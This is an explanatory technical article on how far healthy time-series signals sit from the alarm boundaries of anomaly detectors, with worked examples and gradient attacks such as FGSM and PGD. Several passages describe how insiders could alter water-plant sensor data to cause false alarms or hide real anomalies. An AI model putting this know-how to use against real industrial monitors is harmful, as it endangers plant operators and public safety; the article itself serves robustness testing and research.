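# Finding the smallest change to a healthy time series that sets off an anomaly detector

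## What does it mean for a healthy signal to cross an anomaly detector's alarm boundary?

An anomaly detector for time series monitors measurements from a machine over time and raises an alarm when they stop resembling its training data. Researchers often test these detectors on records from water-treatment plants, spacecraft and computer servers. The training data usually come from normal operation alone, because faults are rare, ill-defined and expensive to label, as Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu explain in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025). A detector trained this way has no description of any fault. It computes a score for how unusual a stretch of signal looks and raises an alarm when the score passes a set limit.

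One can then start from a healthy signal and look for the smallest change that sets off the alarm. Computer vision researchers have studied the equivalent problem for image classifiers since 2014. They use the term "adversarial examples" for inputs with small, deliberate changes that flip a model's output. Work on time-series anomaly detectors came later, and Tariq, Le and Woo still found little of it when they wrote *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022).

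### Windows and scores

Detectors usually work on windows, which are short stretches of fixed length taken from the record at a fixed step called the stride. With several sensors, each window is a block of numbers with a row for every time step and a column for every sensor. In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a water-treatment testbed that logs 51 sensor and actuator values every second. Their windows covered 12 seconds, so each held 612 numbers. A window is healthy if it comes from normal operation and the detector scores it as normal.

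A detector can compute its score from a forecast, a reconstruction or a distance. A pump with a flow sensor and a pressure sensor is enough to show the difference. The two readings normally rise and fall together, and both are in standardised units (the reading minus its training mean, divided by its training standard deviation). To keep the arithmetic short, each window is a single time step, written as (flow, pressure). The current reading is (1.0, 0.6).

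A forecasting detector predicts the current reading from earlier ones and scores the difference between the predicted and actual readings. If the forecast was (0.8, 0.7), the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.01, and the score is their sum, 0.05.

A reconstruction detector compresses the window and rebuilds it, on the assumption that a model trained only on normal data will rebuild abnormal data badly. The model is usually an autoencoder, a neural network that passes its input through a narrow middle layer. For the pump, the simplest version replaces both readings with their average, 0.8. The squared errors are then 0.04 each, and they add up to a score of 0.08. In general, this detector's score is (flow − pressure)² / 2.

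A distance-based detector compares the window with stored normal windows, or clusters of them, and its score is the distance to the nearest one. If the nearest stored reading is (0.9, 0.5), the score is about 0.14. Surveys classify detectors slightly differently. *MSAD* (2025) groups forecasting and reconstruction together as prediction-based, and *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (2026) adds a density-based family of detectors that estimate how common a value or pattern is.

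These detectors can give the same change very different scores. Adding 5 to both pump readings, for example, gives (6.0, 5.6). The reconstruction score stays at 0.08 because the two sensors still differ by 0.4, but the distance to the stored reading jumps to about 7.2, and the forecast error jumps to about 51 if the forecast stays the same. There is also more than one way to disturb a forecasting detector. Jia and colleagues' formulation changes the forecasting model's input and keeps the actual reading fixed, so the alarm comes from a less accurate forecast. In a reconstruction detector, the altered window is both the model's input and the data that the output is compared with.

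Whether a change raises the alarm also depends on how the detector turns raw errors into a final score. Boggia and colleagues describe two ways to combine errors across sensors. One averages them first, so if only one of fifty sensors is disturbed, its error must be fifty times what each sensor would need if all fifty were disturbed equally. The other applies a threshold to each sensor separately and raises the alarm if any sensor exceeds it. Errors can also be averaged across overlapping windows. In *Disjoint or Overlapping?*, Coulaud, Akbarinia and Masseglia (2026) score each time step by its mean squared error over all the windows that contain it. A change that raises the alarm when windows sit end to end may therefore not raise it when they overlap. They report that overlapping windows improved detection for every model they tried, with average relative gains of up to 28%.

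The detector that Jia and colleagues attacked also keeps a running total, for each sensor, of the forecast error beyond a small allowance. If the forecast is off by slightly more than the allowance in the same direction every second, the total will eventually trigger the alarm, even though no single error would do so on its own.

### Where the threshold comes from

In the last step, the detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, give a common fixed rule, which sets τ to the mean of the scores plus some number of standard deviations. Another sets τ to a high quantile of the scores on normal training data, such as the 99th percentile.

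High quantiles are awkward to estimate, because few normal windows score that high. *Bounded AUKS* (2026) points out that the raw quantile can be unstable there, and fits a curve to the tail instead. This method, peaks-over-threshold, begins with a preliminary cut-off u, for instance the 90th percentile, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution (a standard model for extreme values) to the amounts by which normal scores exceed u. The threshold is then

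τ = u + (σ/ξ) · [(q/ζ)^(−ξ) − 1]

where σ and ξ are the fitted scale and shape, ζ is the share of normal scores above u, and q is the false-alarm probability that the engineer is willing to accept. If ξ is close to zero, ζ is 0.1 and q is 0.001, the threshold lands about 4.6σ above u. *FourStat* (2026) describes a related method that fits its curve to the highest score in each block of data. The chosen probability is a target. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) aims at 1% and warns that this is no guaranteed false-positive rate.

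*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) defines the false-alarm rate as the probability of an alarm when no attack is under way. A low threshold raises this rate, while a high one leaves an attacker more room to act undetected. The false-alarm budget is the share of healthy windows that an operator will accept as false alarms. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compares detectors at a budget of 0.1%, which would still mean about 86 false alarms a day for a detector that produces one score a second.

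Some healthy windows therefore score close to the threshold before anyone changes them. Suppose an engineer scores 10,000 healthy windows and sets τ at the 99th percentile. A hundred of them are already false alarms, and the next hundred, between the 98th and 99th percentiles, score just below τ. A stricter false-alarm budget raises τ into the thin part of the tail, which leaves fewer windows just below it, but nearly always some. A healthy window's margin is the gap between its score and τ. For the pump, let τ be 0.5 on the reconstruction score. The reading (1.0, 0.6) scores 0.08, so its margin is 0.42.

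A margin is in units of score, though, so it doesn't measure how far the sensor readings have to move to set off the alarm. A score can climb steeply when the readings move in one direction and stay flat when they move in another. The pump's score, for example, stays flat when both readings rise together.

### The problem stated formally

Let x be a healthy window, written as a list of n numbers (time steps times sensors), and let s(x) be its anomaly score, with s(x) < τ. Let δ be a list of n changes, one for each number in x. The problem is to

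minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ, subject to s(x + δ) ≥ τ.

The bars ‖·‖ denote the experimenter's chosen measure of size. Any δ that meets the condition is a crossing perturbation. The size of the smallest one is the crossing distance, which most of the literature calls the minimum adversarial perturbation. The inputs whose score is exactly τ form the alarm boundary, and x + δ for a smallest δ is a failure point, where the detector switches from normal to alarm. Alarm rules usually require a score greater than τ, while the condition here requires a score of at least τ. With a strict inequality, there would generally be no smallest δ, because a smaller one could always bring x + δ closer to the boundary. For a continuous score, the choice makes no practical difference.

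Three measures of size recur. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L∞ norm is the largest single entry, ignoring sign. The L0 norm counts the entries that are not zero. (L0 is not a norm in the strict mathematical sense, but everyone calls it one.)

The pump's detector reaches its threshold when flow and pressure differ by 1.0. They differ by 0.4 now, so δ must widen the gap by 0.6.

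| Measure | A smallest crossing perturbation (flow, pressure) | Crossing distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 | (+0.3, −0.3) | about 0.42 |
| L∞ | (+0.3, −0.3) | 0.3 |
| L0 | (+0.6, 0) | 1 reading changed |

The third row has an L2 length of 0.6, so the smallest change by one measure is not the smallest by another. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025), a study of attacks on forecasting models, caps two measures at once, the fraction of time steps that an attacker may alter and the amount of change at each.

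Many papers also require x + δ to be a possible input. This is easy for images because a pixel has a minimum and a maximum value. Sensors often have no such range. Jia and colleagues clip their normalised readings to lie between 0 and 1, while Tariq and colleagues impose no range. Neither choice makes the altered signal physically plausible. Whether the resulting alarm is an error depends on what the altered signal describes.

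### Three different experiments

Papers often state the problem above but run a different experiment. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) separates two families of attack on image classifiers, and the distinction applies directly to anomaly detectors. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that flips the output. A fixed-budget attack sets a limit ε in advance and looks for the worst change within it. For a detector, this second attack means maximizing s(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, then checking whether the score has passed τ.

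For the pump, a change within an L∞ budget of 0.1 can widen the gap to at most 0.6, which gives a score of 0.18 and no alarm. A budget of 0.5 allows a gap of up to 1.4, which gives a score of 0.98 and sets off the alarm. An experimenter who tried only those two budgets would learn that the crossing distance is above 0.1 and at most 0.5, but not that it is 0.3.

Both early studies of time-series detectors state the smallest-change problem but then set the allowed change in advance. Tariq and colleagues let every reading move by up to 0.1 standard deviations, while Jia and colleagues shift the sensor values by a fixed 1% or 10%. If a change in such a test sets off an alarm, the crossing distance is at most the size of that change. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, because the attack may have missed a crossing that exists. The pump is simple enough to rule this out by hand, but a neural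 network with 612 inputs is not.

Knowing each window's crossing distance would give us the share of windows that survive any budget ε, since a window survives when its distance exceeds ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, plot this share as a curve for image classifiers and find that the curves of different models can intersect. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking when the budget changed. They also stress that the distance returned by a minimum-norm search is only an upper bound on the true distance.

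Adding random noise, or simulated faults of increasing size, is a different experiment, because nobody chooses the direction of the change. A random change of L2 length 0.6 to the pump reading, well over the crossing distance of 0.42, sets off the alarm in only a quarter of the possible directions. If the boundary is roughly flat, a random change to n numbers typically has about 1/√n of its length pointing towards the boundary, so it needs to be about √n times as long as the best-aimed change. For a window of 612 numbers, it needs to be about 25 times as long. A detector that raises no alarm under noise may therefore still have a very short crossing distance. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines robustness to random noise and robustness to worst-case changes separately, and Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, starts from the observation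 that the same image classifiers can be vulnerable to worst-case changes and fairly robust to random noise.

Noise tests also tend not to measure how many healthy windows cross the alarm threshold. *Benchmarking Inductive Biases for Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), for example, adds Gaussian noise at three strengths, removes up to half the channels and jitters the timing, then reports how well each detector still ranks anomalous stretches above normal ones.

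Blakely's simulated disturbances come closer. He takes telemetry from the normal operation of a simulated chemical process and a real sodium thermal-hydraulic facility, and alters it with patterns such as a slow sensor drift or a small change to a setpoint. Then he counts how often 11 detectors flag the result. But the disturbances represent attacks, so an alarm is correct, and he states that he did not optimise them against any detector. Each pattern comes in four tiers of severity, but the tiers don't strictly order the disturbances by size. For most disturbances, a tier is a probability distribution over magnitudes, and a single draw from the mildest tier can exceed one from the third.

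### Who looks for the crossing, and with what access

An attacker may want to cause false alarms. Jia and colleagues describe an insider who alters the data on its way from the sensors to the controllers while the plant runs normally. The resulting alarms are false, and operators lose confidence in the detector. *RADAMS* (2021) models a related tactic, in which feint attacks trigger so many alerts that operators fail to inspect the one from the real attack. Triggering many alerts does not obviously require small changes. Small changes matter when the attacker must also get past other checks, such as the fixed rules in the water plant's controllers (if the tank level is at or below 500, the inlet valve must be open 12 seconds later). The same attackers may also disguise a real anomaly as normal, which Jia and colleagues consider more dangerous in a physical plant.

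Engineers look for small changes that trigger a detector because they want to know, before they use it, whether ordinary wear, a recalibrated sensor or a slightly different operating point will set it off. *ARTA* (2026) makes this kind of test part of training. A second network finds the time steps in normal windows where changing the readings most affects the anomaly score, and replaces those readings with the sensor's average over the window.

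Finally, analysts want to know what a detector responds to. They can use a counterfactual explanation, which is an altered input, close to the original, for which the model gives a different answer. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026) credits Wachter and colleagues with popularising the idea as a way to explain single predictions without revealing a model's internals. Counterfactuals have been applied to anomaly detectors, but *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) aims to explain windows that already count as anomalous. Starting from a healthy window instead gives the most similar window that the detector would flag.

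How well someone can search for the smallest change depends on their access to the detector. White-box access means having the model's internals, including its gradients, which show how to make small changes to the readings that raise the score fastest. Engineers testing an in-house detector normally have this access. Black-box access means having only the outputs, which may be the score itself or just whether there was an alarm. According to Tariq and colleagues, searching with outputs alone can take hundreds to millions of queries for one input. In their own black-box tests, they avoided making that many queries by building a simpler model of a similar kind, called a surrogate. They computed the perturbations on the surrogate with full access, then applied them to the real detector.

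## How far away is the boundary when it can be calculated exactly?

Finding the smallest perturbation that crosses a neural detector's boundary takes a numerical search, but for some simpler detectors a formula gives it exactly. We can use these formulas to see what makes the crossing distance short, and to compare a change in the most effective direction with a random one or one in a given direction, such as a fault in a single sensor.

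### Two sensors that usually agree

Engineers have long monitored industrial plants with a score that measures how far a reading lies from the training mean, relative to how much healthy readings usually vary in that direction. Let x now stand for a reading minus the training mean. The score is

s(x) = xᵀΣ⁻¹x

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each sensor varies and how closely each pair of sensors varies together. This score is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Process engineers call it Hotelling's T² when they estimate Σ from data. If healthy readings follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the score follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per sensor, and an engineer can look up the threshold for any false-alarm budget. For two sensors and a budget of 1%, τ is 9.21.

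To find the nearest point on the alarm boundary, split x into components along the eigenvectors of Σ. These are perpendicular directions in which healthy readings vary without any correlation between them, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along the i-th direction. If cᵢ is the component of x along that direction, then

s(x) = c₁²/λ₁ + … + cₙ²/λₙ and ‖x‖² = c₁² + … + cₙ²

Each unit of squared length spent on direction i therefore adds 1/λᵢ to the score. The score climbs fastest along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, so the shortest route from the centre to the boundary runs entirely along it. Setting c²/λ_min equal to τ gives the L2 crossing distance from the centre:

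crossing distance = √(τ · λ_min)

Suppose two standardised sensors have a correlation of 0.9. Their correlation matrix has an eigenvalue of 1.9 for the direction in which they move together and 0.1 for the direction in which they move apart. If only one sensor moves, by an amount a, the score is a²/(1 − 0.9²), or a²/0.19.

| Change from the centre | Movement of each sensor at the boundary | L2 length |
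| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposite directions | +0.68, −0.68 | 0.96 |
| One sensor alone | +1.32, 0 | 1.32 |
| Both together | +2.96, +2.96 | 4.18 |

The sensors can rise together by almost three standard deviations each before the alarm goes off. If one rises while the other falls, about two-thirds of a standard deviation each is enough. Neither reading would look odd on its own, since a single Gaussian sensor is more than 0.68 standard deviations from its mean about half the time. But a gap this large between the two sensors is rare, because their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.45 in healthy data and the opposite movements bring it to 1.36, about three times as much.

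A stronger correlation between the sensors brings the boundary closer. The crossing distance is 3.03 in every direction for uncorrelated sensors and falls to 0.30 at a correlation of 0.99. Installing a second thermometer next to the first therefore makes it easier to detect when one of them fails, but a slight recalibration of either can then set off the alarm.

These distances start from the centre, and most healthy readings are somewhere else. The readings (0.4, −0.4) and (1.74, 1.74) both score 3.2, so they have the same margin, about 6.0. But the first is 0.39 from the boundary and the second 0.76, because the first is already partway along the shortest route from the centre to the boundary.

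### When some changes never cross

The pump's reconstruction detector, which uses a single average for both readings, is a small example of principal component analysis (PCA). PCA keeps the few directions in which healthy data vary most and discards the rest. The score is the squared length of the discarded part, which engineers call the squared prediction error (SPE) or the Q statistic. The shortest path to the boundary lengthens the discarded part without changing anything else, so the distance from a reading with score s to the boundary at threshold τ is √τ − √s. For the pump, this is √0.5 − √0.08 = 0.42, which matches the L2 distance found earlier.

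The SPE also responds to broken correlations, as *Maximizing Fault Detectability with Closed-Loop Control* (Sun and Qin, 2018) points out. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, it has directions in which no change of any size raises an alarm, such as an equal rise in both pump readings. *Identifiability-Aware, Cost-Aware Triage of Physical Faults and Measurement-Integrity Anomalies* (Ma, Dang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of discarded dimensions determines how many sensors an attacker must alter to make such a change. The pump has one discarded dimension, and altering both readings is enough. The monitor in that paper covers these directions by also raising an alarm when T², which measures how unusual the retained part is, is too high. A detector with both alarms can still tolerate much larger changes in some directions than in others.

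### The fault size that guarantees an alarm

Since the 1990s, process engineers have asked the related question of how large a fault with a known direction, such as a bias in one sensor, must be before the detector is certain to respond. Dunia and Qin (1998), in *Subspace Approach to Multidimensional Fault Identification and Reconstruction*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for detection with the SPE. Wang and Yu (2002) introduced the term "critical fault magnitude" in their analysis of detectability for PCA monitoring. Yue and Qin, in *Reconstruction-based fault identification using a combined index*, later extended the conditions to a combination of SPE and T², and *Generalization and analysis of sufficient conditions for PCA-based fault detectability and isolability* (2013) extended them to any score with a quadratic form.

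The standard model writes a faulty reading as x* + fξ, where x* is the reading that the plant would have given without the fault, ξ is the fault's direction and f is its size. For quadratic scores, the square root of the score behaves like a length, so the triangle inequality applies:

√s(x* + fξ) ≥ f · √s(ξ) − √s(x*)

If x* is healthy, its term is at most √τ. The left side must then exceed √τ whenever f · √s(ξ) is greater than 2√τ, which means that the alarm is certain for any fault larger than

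f = 2√τ / √s(ξ)

The fault size that guarantees detection is exactly twice the distance from the centre of the ellipse to its boundary in the fault's direction. The factor of two is needed because a healthy reading may start on the far side of the ellipse and have to cross its full width. *Detection and Detectability of Intermittent Faults* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2020) proves for T² that no smaller size gives this guarantee.

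For the two correlated sensors, the guaranteed sizes are 1.92 when the fault moves them in opposite directions, 2.65 when it affects only one and 8.37 when it moves both together. The size depends on how much of the fault shows up in the score. In *Enhanced Multiscale Principal Component Analysis for Improved Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation*, Malluhi, Nounou and Nounou (2022) likewise say that, for the SPE, the fault's projection onto the discarded directions matters more than its raw size.

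A guaranteed size is the length at which a movement in a given direction sets off an alarm from every healthy reading. It is therefore an upper limit on the crossing distance, which is the length of the shortest movement in any direction that sets off an alarm from one particular reading. Many readings are much closer to an alarm than this limit. For Gaussian readings with this covariance, a movement of length 0.96 with the sensors moving in opposite directions puts about 57% of readings above the threshold, even though the guarantee only begins at 1.92. A movement of the same length in which both sensors rise together puts about 2.3% above it, compared with the 1% that are false alarms without any movement.

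The guarantee also assumes that x*, the reading without the fault, would have been below the threshold. Zhao and colleagues note that without this assumption no fault, however large, is certain to be detected, because a Gaussian distribution is unbounded. They add that one could instead accept a small probability of a missed alarm.

Reducing the plant's ordinary variation can also make a smaller fault detectable. In a process simulated by Sun and Qin, the alarm limit on one variable is 2.56, so a fault of size 5.12 is guaranteed to be detected. They then retune the controller to reduce the variable's standard deviation to its minimum, 1.0, without changing the detector or its limit. Allowing for two standard deviations of ordinary variation instead of the full 2.56 lowers the required fault size to 4.56. The detector flags 94.3% of readings with a fault of that size under the original controller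 and 97.7% under the new one.

### Changes that build up over time

Many detectors combine several readings instead of scoring each one separately, which makes small but persistent changes easier to detect. Zhao and colleagues analyse a T² score computed on the average of the last W readings. Averaging reduces random variation, so the threshold can be lower for the same false-alarm rate. With plenty of training data and independent readings, the guaranteed fault size falls in proportion to 1/√W. When the two sensors move in opposite directions, it falls from 1.92 for a single reading to 0.38 for an average of 25.

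But the fault has to last for all 25 readings. If it lasts for only five, the average dilutes it to a fifth of its size, and the guaranteed size rises back to 1.92. With a window of five readings, the guaranteed size would have been only 0.86. When training data is limited, the guaranteed size also can't fall below a certain level, however long the window is, because averaging new readings doesn't remove the uncertainty in the training mean.

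The L2 norm measures the size of the fault over the whole window. For a shift of 0.384 held for 25 readings, it is 0.384 × √25, which is again 1.92. Averaging therefore brings the guaranteed alarm five times closer in the L∞ norm but no closer in the L2 norm.

A cumulative-sum detector goes further, because the best duration of a change depends on the measure. At each step, it adds the latest residual (actual minus forecast) to its running total and subtracts a fixed allowance b. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches τ. Suppose that b is 0.5 and τ is 5, that the total starts at zero, and that the forecast would otherwise be perfect. A constant shift d in the residual then adds d − b per step. To set off the alarm within k steps, it must satisfy

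k(d − b) ≥ τ, or d ≥ b + τ/k

| Steps changed (L0) | Shift per step (L∞) | L2 length, d√k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.16 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 4.24 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 5.5 |

The L2 size equals b√k + τ/√k, which is smallest when k = τ/b. Here k is ten steps, and the minimum is 2√(bτ), or 3.16. A shorter change needs a larger shift at each step to reach the threshold, while a longer one loses more to the allowance, which the detector subtracts at every step. The L∞ size keeps falling as the change gets longer but stays above 0.5, because a shift of 0.5 adds nothing to the total. The smallest change that crosses the threshold is therefore a single spike under L0, a ten-step shift under L2, and a shift as long as the record allows under L∞.

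Two windows with identical readings can have different crossing distances, because the running total also depends on forecast errors from before the window. If ordinary errors have already pushed the total to 3, a single-step shift of 2.5 is enough to set off the detector, and the smallest L2 length drops to 2.0, with the change spread over four steps.

The distance to the boundary also depends on the direction of the change. The water-plant detector that Jia and colleagues attacked keeps two running totals for each sensor, one for forecasts that are too high and one for forecasts that are too low. For one tank-level sensor, the limits are 50 and −2. Ignoring the allowance, readings below the forecast must accumulate 25 times as much error as readings above it to set off the alarm. Jia and colleagues set each limit at the lowest peak of the running total that coincided with a known attack,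 so the limits don't correspond to a chosen false-alarm budget.

The figures in the table are changes to residuals, which can differ from changes to sensor readings. If the forecast doesn't depend on the altered readings, the two are equal. If the forecast repeats the previous reading, raising the sensor readings by a constant amount produces a residual only at the first step. Keeping the residual at 1.0 for ten steps would require raising the reading by another 1.0 at each step, until it was 10 units too high. A neural forecaster usually falls between these cases, which is one reason its crossing distance has no simple formula.

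### Random drift in nuclear-plant data

For a Mahalanobis score, one can also calculate how much longer a random change must be than the best-aimed one. Averaged over all directions, a change of length r from the centre produces a score of r² times the mean of the values 1/λᵢ. Its typical length at the boundary is therefore

√(τ / mean(1/λᵢ))

With two sensors at a correlation of 0.9, this length is 1.32, compared with 0.96 for the best-aimed change. With n sensors, the ratio of the two lengths is 1 when all the eigenvalues are equal. It rises to nearly √n, the ratio for a flat boundary, when one direction has far less variance than the rest. For 96 sensors, √n is almost 10.

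In *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data*, Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026) tested a detector whose inputs are 96 operating parameters, recorded every ten seconds by a reactor simulator. The public dataset contains only 302 samples of normal operation. They randomly chose 200 for training, set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores, and kept the other 102 for testing. The main detector, which uses the Mahalanobis score, flagged one of the 102 unaltered test samples. That is a false-alarm rate of 0.98%, though with so few samples the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02% to 5.34%.

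They then added artificial drift to the ten parameters with the highest variance in the training data. Each parameter followed its own random walk, which could not move more than a set number of standard deviations from the original value. They repeated the experiment ten times at each drift size with different random walks.

| Maximum drift per parameter (standard deviations) | Samples flagged by the Mahalanobis detector (mean ± standard deviation) |
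| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | about the false-alarm rate |
| 0.5 | 1.5% ± 0.7% |
| 1.0 | 5.6% ± 4.3% |
| 2.0 | 64.3% ± 20.9% |
| 5.0 | 93.2% ± 3.1% |

The same detector had flagged 96.61% of samples from simulated accidents, and Ohemeng and Sheldon conclude that this high detection rate does not extend to small, deliberate drift. Their conclusion is fair, but the test does not show that healthy samples are typically one or two standard deviations from the alarm boundary.

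The drift was made of ten independent walks and was not designed to reach the boundary, so whether two parameters moved together or in opposite directions was random. In the two-sensor example, a movement of 0.68 in each sensor reaches the threshold of 9.21 if the signs are opposite, but scores only about 0.5 if they are the same. If the worst case for ten parameters is a particular pattern of rises and falls, random signs produce that pattern or its mirror image once in 512 tries on average. The drift also did not change the other 86 parameters, although the smallest change that reaches the boundary may involve them. The sizes in the table are limits, and because each walk starts near zero, its typical size over the run is at most about 70% of the limit.

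At a limit of 0.5, the test therefore bounds the crossing distance only for the samples it flagged, which are fewer than 2% of the total. Relying on chance was unnecessary for this detector, because its covariance matrix and threshold determine every sample's crossing distance exactly.

The result depends heavily on how well the drift matches the score. Another detector in the same study, a PCA model with ten components, flagged 36.9% of samples at a limit of 0.5 and 87.2% at 1.0. Ohemeng and Sheldon attribute this to the choice of high-variance parameters, which PCA models explicitly. That explanation seems incomplete, since a change that stays within the modelled directions does not change the reconstruction error. A likelier cause is that the independent walks broke the correlations among the ten parameters, and the part of the change that departed from those correlations added to the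 error.

The Mahalanobis detector may also be less sensitive to broken correlations than its formula suggests. With 96 parameters and 200 training samples, the estimated covariance matrix is unreliable, so Ohemeng and Sheldon use shrinkage, which blends it with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction. The second matrix had a weight of about 0.15. Shrinkage raises the smallest eigenvalues, which moves the boundary outwards in the directions where it would otherwise be closest. In the two-sensor example, with τ unchanged, the same weight raises λ_min from 0.1 to 0.235 and the crossing distance from 0.96 to 1.47.

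The accident data could not have revealed this effect. When Ohemeng and Sheldon varied the weight from 0 to 1, the detector's ability to rank accident samples above normal ones barely changed, even though a weight of 1 makes it ignore correlations altogether. The simulated accidents were evidently so large that the detector could recognise most of them without using correlations, but the distance to the nearest boundary point depends almost entirely on correlations.

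Ohemeng and Sheldon also trained on the first 200 normal samples and tested on the last 102, instead of choosing at random. The false-alarm rate rose above 30%, because about half of the parameters had a different distribution in the later part of the record. Normal changes in the plant over the record's roughly 50 minutes moved far more healthy samples across the boundary than an injected drift of up to one standard deviation did in the main experiment.

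## How is the smallest crossing perturbation searched for?

Anyone with white-box access to a neural detector can use the gradient of the anomaly score to guide the search for its alarm boundary. The gradient has one entry for each reading in the window, giving the rate at which the score changes as that reading increases and the others stay fixed. Machine-learning software computes all the entries in a single backward pass through the network.

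### An estimate from one gradient

For small changes, the score is nearly a straight-line function of the readings. If g is the gradient at x, then

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ

The alarm sounds when the added terms make up the margin, τ − s(x). Under L2, the most efficient change moves each reading in proportion to its gradient entry. Under L∞, only the largest movement counts, so the best change moves every reading by the same amount, up where the entry is positive and down where it is negative. The estimated distances are

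L2: (τ − s(x)) / ‖g‖₂

L∞: (τ − s(x)) / ‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the entries without their signs. Suppose a window scores 0.62, the threshold is 1.00, and the gradient has an L2 norm of 4 and an L1 norm of 20. The margin is 0.38, so the boundary is about 0.38/4 = 0.095 away in L2 and 0.38/20 = 0.019 away in L∞.

For squared-error scores, this estimate is much too large at well-fitted windows, where a search for false alarms begins. Suppose a detector has one reading x, the score s(x) = x² and a threshold of 1. At x = 0.1, the score is 0.01 and its slope is 0.2, so the estimate is 0.99/0.2 = 4.95. But the score reaches the threshold at x = 1, only 0.9 away. The slope of a squared error is proportional to the error, so it is small at a well-fitted window, and dividing by it inflates the estimate. Taking the square root of both the score and the threshold fixes this. The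 slope of √s(x) = x is 1, so the estimate becomes (1 − 0.1)/1 = 0.9.

The square root makes the estimate exact for PCA's squared prediction error. For the pump, the raw score gives 0.74 and its square root gives the correct 0.42. The estimate can be far off for other detectors. For the two correlated sensors at (1.74, 1.74), the gradient points in the direction where both rise together, and even the square-root estimate is 1.72, although the boundary is 0.76 away. The gradient reflects the errors a window already has, and other errors may be easier to create.

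At a perfect fit, the squared score has a gradient of zero and its square root has no gradient, so one can linearise the errors instead. If a small change of length r can produce errors of total length up to σr, the boundary is about √τ/σ away. For the Mahalanobis score, σ is 1/√λ_min, which gives the formula √(τ · λ_min) again. For a neural detector, one can find σ and the direction that produces it by passing a trial change through the linearised network and back several times.

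### From one signed step to many small ones

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2015, applies the L∞ direction once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The sign function turns each gradient entry into +1, −1 or 0, so each reading moves by exactly ε or not at all. The experimenter then scores x′. Jia and colleagues use this step against the water-plant detector, taking the gradient of the squared forecast error. They replace the single ε with a separate step size for each component, because valves and pumps have only a few settings. On the normalised scale, the step is 0.5 for a valve, 1 for a pump, and 0 for any component they want to leave alone. Clipping then cancels some of the moves. A pump that is already on has the value 1, so a positive step takes it to 2 and clipping brings it back to 1.

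FGSM needs only one gradient, but it tests a single size in a single direction. At (1.74, 1.74), both gradient entries are positive, so FGSM raises both sensors by ε, which must reach 1.22 to set off the alarm. Raising one sensor by 0.55 and lowering the other by the same amount would also set it off.

The basic iterative method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described in 2016, takes many small steps in the direction of the gradient's sign and recomputes the gradient after each. One can use it to look for a small crossing perturbation by stopping at the first step that raises the alarm. With s(x) = x², steps of 0.05 from x = 0.1 reach the threshold after 18 steps, a total change of 0.9. The small gradient doesn't slow the search, because the method uses only its sign. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image classifiers and found that nearly all the best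 ones also keep the gradient's size from affecting the step size. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

The first point where the path crosses the boundary may not be the one nearest the original series. If the last step overshoots, bisecting between the last two points corrects the overshoot. But the path may also have reached the boundary somewhere other than its nearest point, and bisection doesn't correct that.

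Signed steps also suit L∞ much better than L2. If the window in the earlier example has 612 readings, moving them all by 0.019 gives an L2 length of 0.47, five times the L2 estimate of 0.095, because much of the movement goes into readings that hardly affect the score. The change can also be conspicuous on a plot. *SWAP* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a sawtooth of sharp peaks, and reports that an earlier method that penalised the L2 size of the change cut the noise by nearly half. Adding a penalty on differences between neighbouring time steps made the change smoother still, but fewer attacks succeeded.

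### Bisecting over a fixed budget

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues published in 2018, looks for the worst change within a fixed budget ε. Against an anomaly detector, it takes steps to raise the anomaly score and brings the change back within the budget after each one. Under L∞, it trims any entry larger than ε in magnitude to that size, and under L2, it shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer. According to Tariq and colleagues, PGD differs from the basic iterative method only in starting from a random point within the budget and repeating the search from new random points.

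The example with two correlated sensors shows why a random start helps. At (1.74, 1.74) with an L∞ budget of 0.6, the basic iterative method raises both sensors by 0.6 and reaches a score of 5.8, below the alarm threshold of 9.21. About 72% of random starts within the same budget lead the method to raise one sensor by 0.6 and lower the other by 0.6, which gives a score of 10.4 and sets off the alarm. The chance that five random starts all fail to set off the alarm is about 0.2%.

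One can get a distance from PGD by bisecting over ε. Suppose PGD finds an alarm with a budget of 0.5. The next run uses 0.25, which becomes the new upper end of the interval if the run finds an alarm and the new lower end if it doesn't. After nine such runs, the interval is narrower than 0.001. With 40 steps and five random starts per run, the nine runs take up to 1,800 gradients for one window.

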